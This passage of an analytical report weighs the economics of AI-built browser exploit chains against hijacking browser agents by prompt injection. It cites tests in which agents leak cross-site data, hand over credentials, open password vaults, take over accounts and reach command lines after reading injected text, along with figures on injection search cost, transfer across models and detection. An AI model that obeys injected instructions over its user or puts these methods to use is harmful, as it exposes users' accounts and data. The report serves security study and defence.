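
Only the Chrome attack is a full chain from a web page to the computer. The Safari attack stays inside the browser but defeats the same-origin policy, which gives the attacker access similar to what Trail of Bits obtained from hijacked agents.

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), Anthropic describes the work as needing "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but doesn't say what people did at each step or how much the work cost. The five chains are therefore strong evidence about how much skill an attacker would need with such a model, but weak evidence about how much the attacker would spend.

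Keeping the strongest models private gives defenders some time, but perhaps not much. XBOW used a model that anyone could pay for. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati gave several public models a similar task, and the strongest took over the renderer of a recent Chrome version with limited nudging. Three months earlier, he had needed to guide an older model through much of the work.

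*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues that the ability to find such flaws depends largely on the software that organises a model's work. It reports reproducing frontier models' findings with ordinary commercial models. Pesoli and colleagues give a reason to discount that kind of test. Someone who knows which component contains a bug has already done part of the search, and may build tools that suit that bug especially well. A fairer measure is how much time and money a system needs to make its first useful discovery when nobody has told it where to look. XBOW's chain meets that standard better, since its agents found bugs that were new to the company.

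### From a suspected bug to a working chain

Pesoli and colleagues classify bugs by how much work has gone into each. A candidate is a suspected bug, a validated finding is one that the software's maintainers have confirmed, and an exploitable one also has a plausible route of attack. Building a working exploit chain takes more work. AI has most clearly lowered the cost of finding candidates.

To the costs in the previous section, which included G for the search and V for checking its results, a defender adds two more. R is the cost of preparing a fix, with tests and an explanation, and T is the cost of reviewing it, setting priorities and getting it to users. With n candidates, of which a share s are real,

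cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (n × s).

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other issues. The widely repeated description of the old flaw as a "$20,000 bug" is therefore wrong, because that sum covered all the runs. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

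In another campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 of them as security vulnerabilities, 14 of high severity, so its staff had about five reports to review for each vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues say all 112 reports described real bugs, so the other 90, which Pesoli and colleagues treat as validation overhead, were not false alarms. Much of the work was deciding which bugs affected security.

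Checking the reports can cost as much as the search. If an expert spent between half an hour and two hours on each of the 112 reports, the total would be $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The paper assumes these times because Mozilla hasn't published its hours.

An attacker doesn't have to pay for fixing bugs, and can stop searching after finding enough for one chain. But the attacker must then join the bugs, make the result reliable and keep it secret, and the model doesn't include the cost of those stages. Pesoli and colleagues therefore argue that finding candidate bugs cheaply won't reduce the price of a finished chain to the cost of running an AI model. XBOW's experience partly supports them, because people still steered the work. It also shows the later stages getting cheaper, since the agents helped to develop every part of the exploit.

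### Will the same tools favour defenders?

Pesoli and colleagues expect fixing bugs to replace finding them as the main bottleneck. Mozilla attributed 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview, 180 of them high severity, and in April 2026 it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. To do so, it connected the model to its existing testing systems, removed duplicates, checked patches and managed their release. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who have no such system. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview that month, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

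Google is trying to automate this stage for Chrome. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes a system in which one AI agent proposes several fixes for a bug, a second criticises them and others write tests. Developers examine the results. Chrome's recent record is fairly good. On 25 August and 3 September, within four weeks of the chain's completion, Google released fixes for the two XBOW bugs that have public identifiers. By 20 October it had also fixed 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, all of critical or high severity. Thirteen were sandbox escapes.

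The security researcher Chauvin argues that bug-finding eventually favours defenders when it is dense, meaning thorough enough to find most of the bugs in the code. When searches are sparse, an attacker and a defender looking through the same code usually find different bugs, so the defender's fixes leave most of the attacker's bugs unfixed. As both searches become denser, they find more of the same bugs, and each fix is more likely to remove one the attacker wanted.

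The effect is stronger for chains. If an attacker needs one bug at each of three barriers, and a defender finds and fixes a share d of the bugs at each, then (1 − d)³ of the possible three-bug combinations survive. That is one in eight if the defender fixes half the bugs, and one in a thousand at 90%. An attacker needs only one combination that works, so the early fixes may do little to protect users. Defenders benefit most when they have removed nearly all the usable bugs at one or more barriers.

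A software maker can also search new code for bugs before releasing it, while there are no users to attack. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues still expect a difficult transition, in which attackers could have the advantage.

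It isn't clear that nearly all of Chrome's bugs are gone. If they were, Anthropic would have had trouble finding 62 serious ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google quadrupled its base rewards for memory safety bugs in October, so it evidently still wants outsiders to look for them.

Chauvin's argument is weakest where patching is slow, because attackers can build an exploit from a published fix before users install it. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes using a published fix to build an exploit for an application that shipped with an outdated copy of Chrome. The work took $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of human help. Part of the attack also worked on the researcher's own Chrome because he hadn't yet updated it.

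Such an exploit works only on outdated software, but it costs a small fraction of what XBOW spent. Anthropic attributed a large fraction of the real-world harm from security flaws to publicly known flaws that have been patched on only some devices. Pesoli and colleagues also cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck on 884 flaws, in all kinds of software, that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. For 71% of them, the first known attack came after the day the flaw was publicly listed.

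AI could therefore help people who update within a day but harm those who take a month. Attackers need less time to build an exploit after a fix appears, and owners don't benefit from defenders using AI to find bugs until they install the fixes. Updating Chrome also can't fix flaws in graphics drivers, which the Android exploit chain in the first section partly relied on.

### Exploits that wear out sooner

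The risk of rediscovery that d'Antoine sees in "half-days" also affected XBOW. Google already knew about a bug in one version of XBOW's chain, so a fix could have broken the attack at any time. XBOW had built the exploit from replaceable parts and prepared spares, so it replaced the bug and the chain still worked.

A chain is more exposed to rediscovery than a single bug, because fixing any one of its bugs breaks it. If each bug has a 5% chance each month that somebody finds it and the maker fixes it, a single bug lasts 20 months on average. If the discoveries are independent, a chain of three has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of surviving each month and lasts about seven months on average. If better tools raise the monthly chance for each bug to 15%, the chain's average life falls to 2.6 months.

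These rates are invented, but they show why an attacker's total costs may fall by less than the cost of producing a chain. A $900,000 chain that lasts seven months costs about $129,000 per month of use, while a $60,000 chain that lasts 2.6 months costs about $23,000. The attacker still saves a lot in this example, and rediscovery would have to shorten the cheaper chain's life to about two weeks to cancel the saving. Spare bugs also help, because replacing one bug should cost less than building a new chain.

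The research organisation RAND found, in a study that Pesoli and colleagues cite, that zero-days could survive for years. Buyers who paid millions for an exploit could count on using it for part of that time. If zero-days start to last much less time, fewer buyers will pay so much for a single exploit, and more may want a team that can keep supplying new ones. That would suit organisations with steady funding better than a thief who wants to buy just one exploit.

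### What the count of attacks shows

If cheap exploits had already reached criminals in large numbers, more Chrome zero-days should be turning up in attacks, but the count has not surged. It reached eight by 10 November 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to about nine. Yearly totals from 2022 to 2025 were between eight and ten.

The zero-day count can't show that exploits are still expensive, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Pesoli and colleagues point out that skilled groups often choose targets whose computers send little data to security firms, and that some exploits disappear without any public account. The count also measures bugs rather than victims, so a zero-day used against one journalist counts as much as one used against a million shoppers. Attacks on bugs that Google has already fixed aren't counted.

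The timing limits this evidence further. XBOW finished its chain in August, and a criminal group that began similar work then might not have used the result by November, or might not have been caught. Better defence could also hide a rise in attackers' abilities. If AI helped attackers build more exploits but also helped Google remove the bugs they relied on, the number of successful zero-days could stay flat.

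The count would probably also stay flat if criminals still had cheaper ways to steal the same money, such as using stolen passwords. A $60,000 Chrome exploit chain would have to compete with those methods and, when the victim uses a browser agent, with instructions written into a web page.

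## What can an attacker do with a hijacked agent?

An attacker who has used a full exploit chain controls the computer and can read its files, use the accounts open in its browser and install software that stays there. Researchers have obtained much of the same access by hijacking browser agents with text. In their tests, agents passed private data from one website to another, handed over passwords and helped take over accounts. In a few cases, the attacker gained a command line on the user's machine. How much an attacker gets depends on the product, its settings and what the user has asked the agent to do.

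### Reading data from other websites

The same-origin policy keeps websites from reading each other's data. Bypassing it normally takes an exploit like the Safari attack that Anthropic's internal model built. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) asked whether an agent could carry data from one site to another without one.

Manual tests in January and February 2026 covered seven products: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity Comet. Some test pages embedded a page from a different website in a frame, the way many sites embed adverts. Four agents read the embedded page: Gemini, Claude, Comet, and Atlas in Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

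A thief also needs the agent to obey the page and send the data out. All four agents could type text into a page when the user asked, but when the user told them to do whatever the page instructed, only Atlas complied. On Atlas, the researchers had the outer page steal data from the embedded one, and vice versa. For the other three, they found the conditions for a theft but did not carry one out. They weren't trying to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals show only that a simple attempt failed.

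An embedded page rarely contains secrets, because many sites forbid other sites from embedding their pages and browsers often withhold login cookies from frames. The greater danger is a malicious advert that reads the page around it. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, gives the example of an advert on an email site that takes information from the user's messages. Atlas and Claude could also read passwords that the page showed only as dots.

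The researchers reported their findings to every company more than 60 days before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with them. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. By June, Perplexity had also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. No company is on record as having fixed the problem. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the work, and Microsoft's Edge was among the more restricted products, but the test pages are public, so others can check the comparison.

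Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such leaks happen when the page contains a real injection. In each run, the user had the agent handle private information on one site, such as an email account or a bank. The user then gave it an ordinary task on a second page, where the researchers had placed an injection. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact targeted data into the second page.

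In total, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which model it used. The leaks stopped when the researchers removed the injections. Leak rates varied greatly with the type of page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the second page was an online form that the attacker owned, but in only 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub page where the attacker could only post. The tests used imitation websites and three runs for each pair of sites, so the results give a rough idea of reliability but can't predict how often a criminal would succeed.

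In these tests the agent already had the private data in its working history, but the agents that Trail of Bits examined could fetch such data from sites where the user was logged in. In one test, the firm sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or pieces of other messages. In another test, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent silently logged them into an account the attacker controlled, where they might then enter private information. The makers of these products declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name them, and users can't tell whether their own browser had or still has these flaws.

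### Passwords, files and whole accounts

In a test by the security firm LayerX, the user opened a malicious page and asked the agent to play a game on it. The agent then copied credentials from a GitHub page where the user was logged in and gave them to the attacker. This happened with all six tools tested: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

The credentials were dummies that imitated those people use to log in to servers remotely. With real ones, the attacker could have got into those servers long after the game was over. LayerX showed that each tool could fail this way but gave no success rate. LayerX reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's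 patch failed and the three smaller companies did not answer.

The attacks on Comet that Zenity (2026) announced in March needed only an ordinary request from the user. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attacker sent a calendar invitation and the user asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet then searched the user's computer, opened a file of dummy credentials and sent its contents to the attacker's website. In one version Comet warned the user after sending the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

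Perplexity rated the flaw critical and blocked the agent from opening local files, regardless of any instructions on a web page. Zenity found a way around the first patch within days. It confirmed a second patch on 13 February 2026, almost four months after its original report, but later found and reported another way around the block.

A second investigation, also part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, targeted the password manager 1Password. The user again asked Comet only to deal with a meeting. If the 1Password extension was unlocked, as it could be for up to eight hours by default, Comet could open the user's vault and send a stored username and password to the attacker. In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the password to the whole vault and sent the attacker the secret key needed to sign in from a new device. A second login factor would have stopped the attacker from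 signing in afterwards, but not from stealing individual passwords while the vault was open.

Perplexity responded by improving detection and asking for confirmation more often. 1Password added settings that can block the attack, but users have to turn them on.

Zenity extended the work to five browsers and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. In a test described in Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox that contained one malicious email. The agent copied the user's Gmail messages, shared the entire Google Drive and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. In another test, Atlas followed a link under a social media post and sent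 phishing messages from the user's own WhatsApp account. Atlas also helped order goods from Amazon on the user's card for delivery to the attacker.

Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click on anything malicious, but the user does have to give the agent a task, such as handling email or meetings, that exposes it to the attacker's text. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and it publishes the attacks that worked without saying how often they failed. It reported the August findings to the companies but doesn't say in its account which flaws have been fixed.

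### Getting from the browser to the computer

Three of the August attacks went beyond websites and files. Many developers run tools on their own computers that accept commands from a browser on the same machine. Zenity found that Comet could use such tools to give the attacker a command line with full control of the computer. Gemini in Chrome did the same through a program for writing and running code, and Edge's agent corrupted a database. Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their agents from reaching local addresses, but Zenity quickly got past the restrictions.

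This is close to what a full exploit chain provides, and the attacker needed no memory corruption bug. But the attack worked only because the user was already running a program that could execute commands or change a database.

Some agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, can run commands themselves. People could send Claude Desktop work from a browser through a feature called Dispatch. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed in November 2026 that a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. The attack used an extension rather than text on a page, so it was not an injection, but it shows how quickly control of a browser can become control of a machine when an agent connects the two. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, though Weizman says other Claude features have a similar design.

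### How the access compares

| | Full chain | Hijacked browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in accounts | Generally every account open in the browser | Accounts the agent can reach, unless its maker blocks the site or requires confirmation |
| Control of the device | Yes | Usually none, but some tests reached files or a command line |
| Persistence | Spyware can remain until someone removes it | Ends with the task, unless the agent changes an account or leaves something in its memory |
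| Reliability | Varies: one prize-winning Chrome sandbox escape worked 70–80% of the time | Varies: Comet and Atlas leaked data in 61–67% of runs by Wang and colleagues |
| Visibility to the user | Can be invisible | Often visible to a user who watches the agent, but some attacks ran in the background |
| Dependence on the user's task | Opening a web page can be enough | The agent must read the attacker's text while doing a task |
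| Who can repair the flaw | The maker of the browser, operating system or driver, once users update | The agent's developer can close particular routes, but nobody can yet rule out injections |

A hijack normally ends when the agent finishes its task, but the attacker can use it to gain lasting access. A changed password or a shared folder stays in place until someone notices. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that injected text can make browser agents authorise access that wasn't part of the user's task. In one of Zenity's tests, Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, which exposed the source code and would have kept it exposed after the task ended.

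An attacker can also leave false information for the agent to find later. Zenity planted invented entries in users' browser histories, which several agents treated as facts about the user. The entries stay until the user clears the history. Lukasz Olejnik describes a malicious page that writes an instruction into ChatGPT's memory, where it affects every later chat on any device until the user finds and deletes it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw signs that some agents mix up information from different websites in their memories. For instance, an agent might recognise a fake bank page when it visits, but later give the user the phone number from that page.

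Prompt injection and memory corruption differ even more in how developers fix them. A patch can remove a memory corruption bug for good, but a developer who blocks one injection leaves countless others, and Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, argues that there is no way to block them as a class with current language models. Developers can instead restrict what the agent can do, as Perplexity did with local files, although Zenity's bypasses show that this can take several attempts. Some companies also have to make changes when their software has no flaw. 1Password's vault worked as designed, but the company still had to add settings because Comet could act as the user.

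### Can an injection replace an exploit?

A hijacked agent is often enough for a thief who wants money from ordinary people. Most of what such a thief could sell or spend is in online accounts, so control of the computer would add little. Email accounts are especially useful because many other services send password resets there. The agent is also already logged in on the user's own device, so the thief doesn't have to get past a second login factor or avoid suspicion over a sign-in from an unfamiliar place. If account access is all the thief needs, v may be about the same for a hijacked agent as for a full chain.

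However, q may be much lower, because several things have to go right. Let u be the chance that the target asks an agent to handle the attacker's text, o the chance that the agent obeys it, and g the chance that the agent can then reach something valuable. The chance of success is

q = u × o × g.

Suppose that one target in five asks an agent to handle the text, two in three of those agents obey the injected instructions, and half of those can reach a useful account. Then q is about 7%, even though the injection works two times in three. The values for u and g are invented, but they show why a laboratory success rate can't go directly into the profit condition. In most tests, the user gives the agent exactly the task the attack requires, so u is 1, and the researchers have already logged in to the account they want to steal from, so g is close to 1.

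Agent makers can reduce g. Anthropic, for example, blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. A thief may still reach the user's money through email or a shop that has the user's card on file, but blocking a site removes a direct route to it.

For ordinary account theft, prompt injection is mainly an alternative to phishing, since thieves can still use fake login pages and stolen passwords. It adds to the danger when it reaches people who wouldn't fall for a fake login page, or when it works inside a session that an attacker couldn't open with a stolen password alone.

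Spying often requires more than access to an account. Spyware on a phone can record calls, track the owner's movements and read encrypted messages for months, whether or not the owner is using an agent. A hijacked browser agent can't do this, and a failed injection may stay in the target's inbox or calendar and alert them to the attack.

Some spying needs only one successful theft, though. Someone who wants a copy of a mailbox or shared drive could be satisfied with what Zenity got from Claude in Chrome, and a folder that stays shared would keep supplying new documents. An agent that can run code narrows the difference further, since the attacker could use it to install spyware. Software developers are the most exposed, because they are the most likely to run the local tools that Zenity used, and their computers often hold source code and the keys to company servers. A diplomat's phone is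 much less likely to have anything similar on it.

An attacker can also combine an injection with a browser exploit by using the injection to send the agent to a page that contains the exploit. The attacker then doesn't have to persuade the user to open the page. Trail of Bits warns of this combination because many agentic browsers run outdated versions of Chromium, so even an old exploit could let an attacker who has hijacked the agent take control of the computer.

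## What does a working injection cost, and how far can it be reused?

Finding text that hijacks an AI agent can cost less than a dollar in computing time if the agent uses a fairly weak model, and probably hundreds of dollars if it uses a stronger one. By comparison, XBOW spent $40,000 on AI charges alone for its Chrome exploit chain. But the lower figures come from tests that favoured the attacker, and text that works in one test may fail on the next user's agent. The cost per victim depends on how many agents the same text can hijack and how long it keeps working.

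An attacker has to find a text that works, get access to a copy of the target for testing, place the text where agents will read it, and replace it when it stops working. Searching and testing are part of the fixed cost F. Placing the text is too if one post reaches everybody, but an attacker who emails each victim pays for every email. Replacing the text is a running cost for as long as the attack lasts.

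Researchers have measured the search for a working injection in some detail, but the cost of test access only in part. They have hardly measured the cost of placing the injected text, because most tests put it directly in front of the agent. There seem to be no published figures on what real attackers spend on replacement injections.

### What the search costs

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give unusually complete figures for an automated tool that searches for injections. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In each scenario, the user asks the agent for something ordinary, and the attacker wants it to do something else, such as send a colleague a phishing link. The two targets were Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic runs on its own servers.

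The tool tried texts one at a time in each scenario until one worked or it reached a limit. The table shows the totals, with the number of hijacked scenarios calculated from the published percentages.

| Target model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Total attempts | GPU-hours | Scenarios hijacked | Attempts per hijacked scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 946 | not given | 98 of 946 | 10 |
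| Qwen3.6-35B | up to 133 | 91,000 | 29 | 231 of 946 | 394 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | up to 529 | 305,400 | 96 | 406 of 946 | 752 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | up to 601 | 229,100 | 145 | 647 of 948 | 354 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 97 | not given | 4 of 97 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | up to 133 | 11,400 | 4 | 5 of 97 | 2,280 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | up to 529 | 44,500 | 12 | 6 of 97 | 7,417 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | up to 601 | 54,800 | 19 | 6 of 97 | 9,133 |

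The rows with one attempt show how well a single ready-made text worked. The longer searches differed in method as well as in number of attempts, which is why the one with up to 601 attempts did so much better against Qwen than the one with up to 529. The last column includes attempts on scenarios that the tool never hijacked.

Each success against Qwen took 8 to 14 minutes of GPU time, or 25 to 47 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour. For Haiku, the GPU-hours cover only the attacker's side, not Anthropic's fees for running the target.

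A rough estimate can fill that gap. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Anthropic's best public model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. If each attempt reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, it costs 12 cents, and the 44,500 attempts would cost $5,340, or $890 for each of the six successes. Haiku is smaller and should cost less to run, but the same number of attempts might achieve less against the best model.

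Averages also obscure how many more attempts each new success takes after the easy ones. The ready-made text hijacked Haiku in four scenarios at the first attempt. The search with up to 529 attempts added only two more, or one for about every 22,000 attempts. Against Qwen, it added one for about every 1,000. Two scenarios are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large.

An attacker can train a model in advance to need fewer attempts later. Damianakis and Psounis also ran a rival tool, Climbing the Hill, which first trains its own attacking model. They estimate that this training takes at least about 78 GPU-hours. On the first attempt, the tool hijacked Qwen in 42.6% of scenarios, four times as many as the ready-made text. But with 100 attempts per scenario against Haiku, it succeeded in only five of 97 scenarios, one more than the ready-made text.

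All these tools had advantages that a criminal would lack. AutoPI had access to the user's request and received feedback after each attempt on whether the agent had obeyed. The totals also leave out the researchers' own time. But a criminal doesn't need to succeed in every kind of scenario and can concentrate on the easy ones.

### Testing where the provider can see it

Someone developing a Chrome exploit can test it on their own computer without Google seeing the failures. But every test of an injection on a hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can look for accounts that repeatedly send suspicious text and close them.

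The attacker could test on a downloaded model instead. *Learning to Inject* (2026) treats something like this as the realistic case, because attackers can't watch a stranger's agent. They must develop their text on stand-in models and tasks, then hope it works on the real target. Testing this way is cheap and hard to detect, but text that works on a weak stand-in often fails on a stronger model. Attackers may therefore have to choose between testing in private and testing on something close to the real target.

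### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, then

expected cost per success = a / p.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives values of p for human attackers in a public contest. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's reply to the user also gave no sign of it.

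The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 200 attempts per success against Opus and 12 against Gemini. If an attempt takes an expert five minutes at $100 an hour, each attempt costs about $8.30, and a success costs about $1,700 against Opus and $98 against Gemini. Software that did equally well at 12 cents per attempt would reduce the cost of a success to $24 and $1.40, respectively.

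The five-minute figure is a guess. The contestants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would have to find out first. But they showed no sign of running out of ideas, since for every model, later successes took about as many attempts as earlier ones.

A second formula gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts, provided that the attempts are independent:

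chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a per-attempt success rate p of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 200 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. Measured results are less alarming than this calculation, which implies that a patient attacker can hijack almost any agent.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a benchmark of especially strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports rates for Opus 4.6 when it controls a computer through the screen. The other figures in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model.

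| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, collected attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
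| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, controlling a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overstates the risk to defenders in every row because the attempts are not independent. The last row shows this most clearly. Anthropic ran 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The rate in the other 13 was zero, so the average does not match the rate in any scenario.

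The same thing happens whenever some targets are much easier than others. Suppose one agent in ten obeys half of all attempts and the other nine never obey. The average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts. The true chance for an agent picked at random is 10%, because repeated attempts don't help against the other nine. Attempts can also fail together because their texts are similar and whatever stops one stops the rest.

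Detection lowers the attacker's chances further. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposes a success score for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The score falls as the number of calls to the model rises, because each call gives the model's operator another chance to notice the attack. One method that kept revising its prompts had a 60% success rate but scored 48% after this penalty. Menon and Cheng chose the size of the penalty themselves and did not test how often real monitoring would catch an attacker.

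A simple calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of ending the attack, perhaps because the provider closes the account. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is then only

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If p is 0.5% and d is 2%, the attacker has about a 20% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without detection, the chance of success would be 63% after 200 attempts and would keep rising towards 100%. The value of d is invented, and an attacker who tests privately can keep it close to zero until they deploy the injection.

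These corrections matter most for an attacker who needs to hijack one particular agent. An attacker who places a text where 10,000 agents will read it can expect 50 hijacks at an average success rate of 0.5%, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run the same model, the attacks may succeed or fail together, and the attacker could get several thousand hijacks or none.

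### Carrying over to other models

An attacker usually doesn't know which model a stranger's agent uses, so an injection is worth more if it works on several. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. Attacks transferred well from robust models to weaker ones but poorly in the other direction. Of these attacks, the 44 that had hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had hijacked Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

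Studies of other kinds of agent found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested text hidden in scientific papers to ask AI reviewers for better scores. Texts developed on GPT-5 raised the scores two other models gave by 2.19 and 2.72 points, but texts developed on a DeepSeek model raised the scores GPT-5 gave by only 0.15.

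In the contest, a successful injection against Opus 4.5 took 17 times as many attempts as one against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra attempts can still be worthwhile for an attacker who wants to target users of all the models, because an injection that works on Opus 4.5 will probably work on more vulnerable models too. An injection developed on a more vulnerable model works mainly on similarly vulnerable ones.

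An injection that worked once may not work again, even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first succeeded, the success rate was at least 50%, but many attacks failed the second time. Old attacks also work less often on newer models. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks from a later contest, chosen because they carried over well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were more vulnerable, and attacks on one of them, Luna, succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

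### Carrying over to other users

The same injection can work against one user of an agent and fail against another only because they asked the agent to do different things. The ready-made text in the AutoPI tests hijacked Qwen in 98 scenarios. Almost all of those 98 were in banking, travel and Slack, although more than half of the scenarios tested were office tasks. When Damianakis and Psounis used the same text against the same model in the 41 scenarios from the public contest, it never worked.

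*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 user tasks, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. For one group of 20 attacks, the rate reached 51.6% when the user asked for help with technical writing. Tasks about computer security were no safer than others, with rates of 36.5% and 49.1% for two of them. The chance that an agent obeys (o in the previous section) therefore depends on the user's request as well as the text and the model.

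Some injection texts work across many tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single contestant wrote all of them, changing a few words each time. With such a template, the next attack takes much less work. However, the researchers found the group by searching among successful attacks, so its size doesn't show how often the same template failed.

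Making an injected text more general can also make the attack easier to notice, because the agent may fail at the user's own task and give the user a reason to check what it did instead. In *Learning to Inject*, agents completed the user's task nearly as often as usual when the attacker reused a text with one fixed goal across banking tasks, but less often when the text had to serve different goals in different settings.

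The users in these experiments are all simulated. Real users also differ in their settings, connected accounts and agents' memories, so reusing an injection on different users is probably less reliable than it was in the tests.

### One post for every trading agent

Placing the text costs least when many agents read the same source. Anthropic warns that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose victims. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) worked out what this might mean for AI agents that trade shares after reading the news.

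Most of the attacks used false news reports, which supply false evidence for a decision the agent was going to make anyway. They give the agent no instructions, so they are not prompt injections. Over roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 American shares, false information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average. Ordinary prompt injections did so 14% of the time. Two short false reports changed the decision for all 15 shares in every repetition.

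Writing a false report with AI costs less than a cent and posting it costs almost nothing. Each additional agent that reads it adds no cost, so the marginal cost c is zero. In one test, the false report still worked every time when it was surrounded by up to 240 other headlines in the feed. When the 12 strongest reports were tried on four models from three companies, each model changed its decision in 46% to 72% of trials.

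The reports were less reusable across shares. A report about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so the attacker needs a separate report for each company. This is a minor obstacle because each report costs less than a cent. Small changes in presentation mattered more, and some cut the success rate from 100% to zero without altering the claim.

Even so, a single false report earned very little. It could make an agent with $20,000 to spend place about $16,000 of trades, but on average this changed the account's final value by only $30 or $125, depending on whether the report was good or bad news. Ordinary market movements were much larger than the effect of one forced trade.

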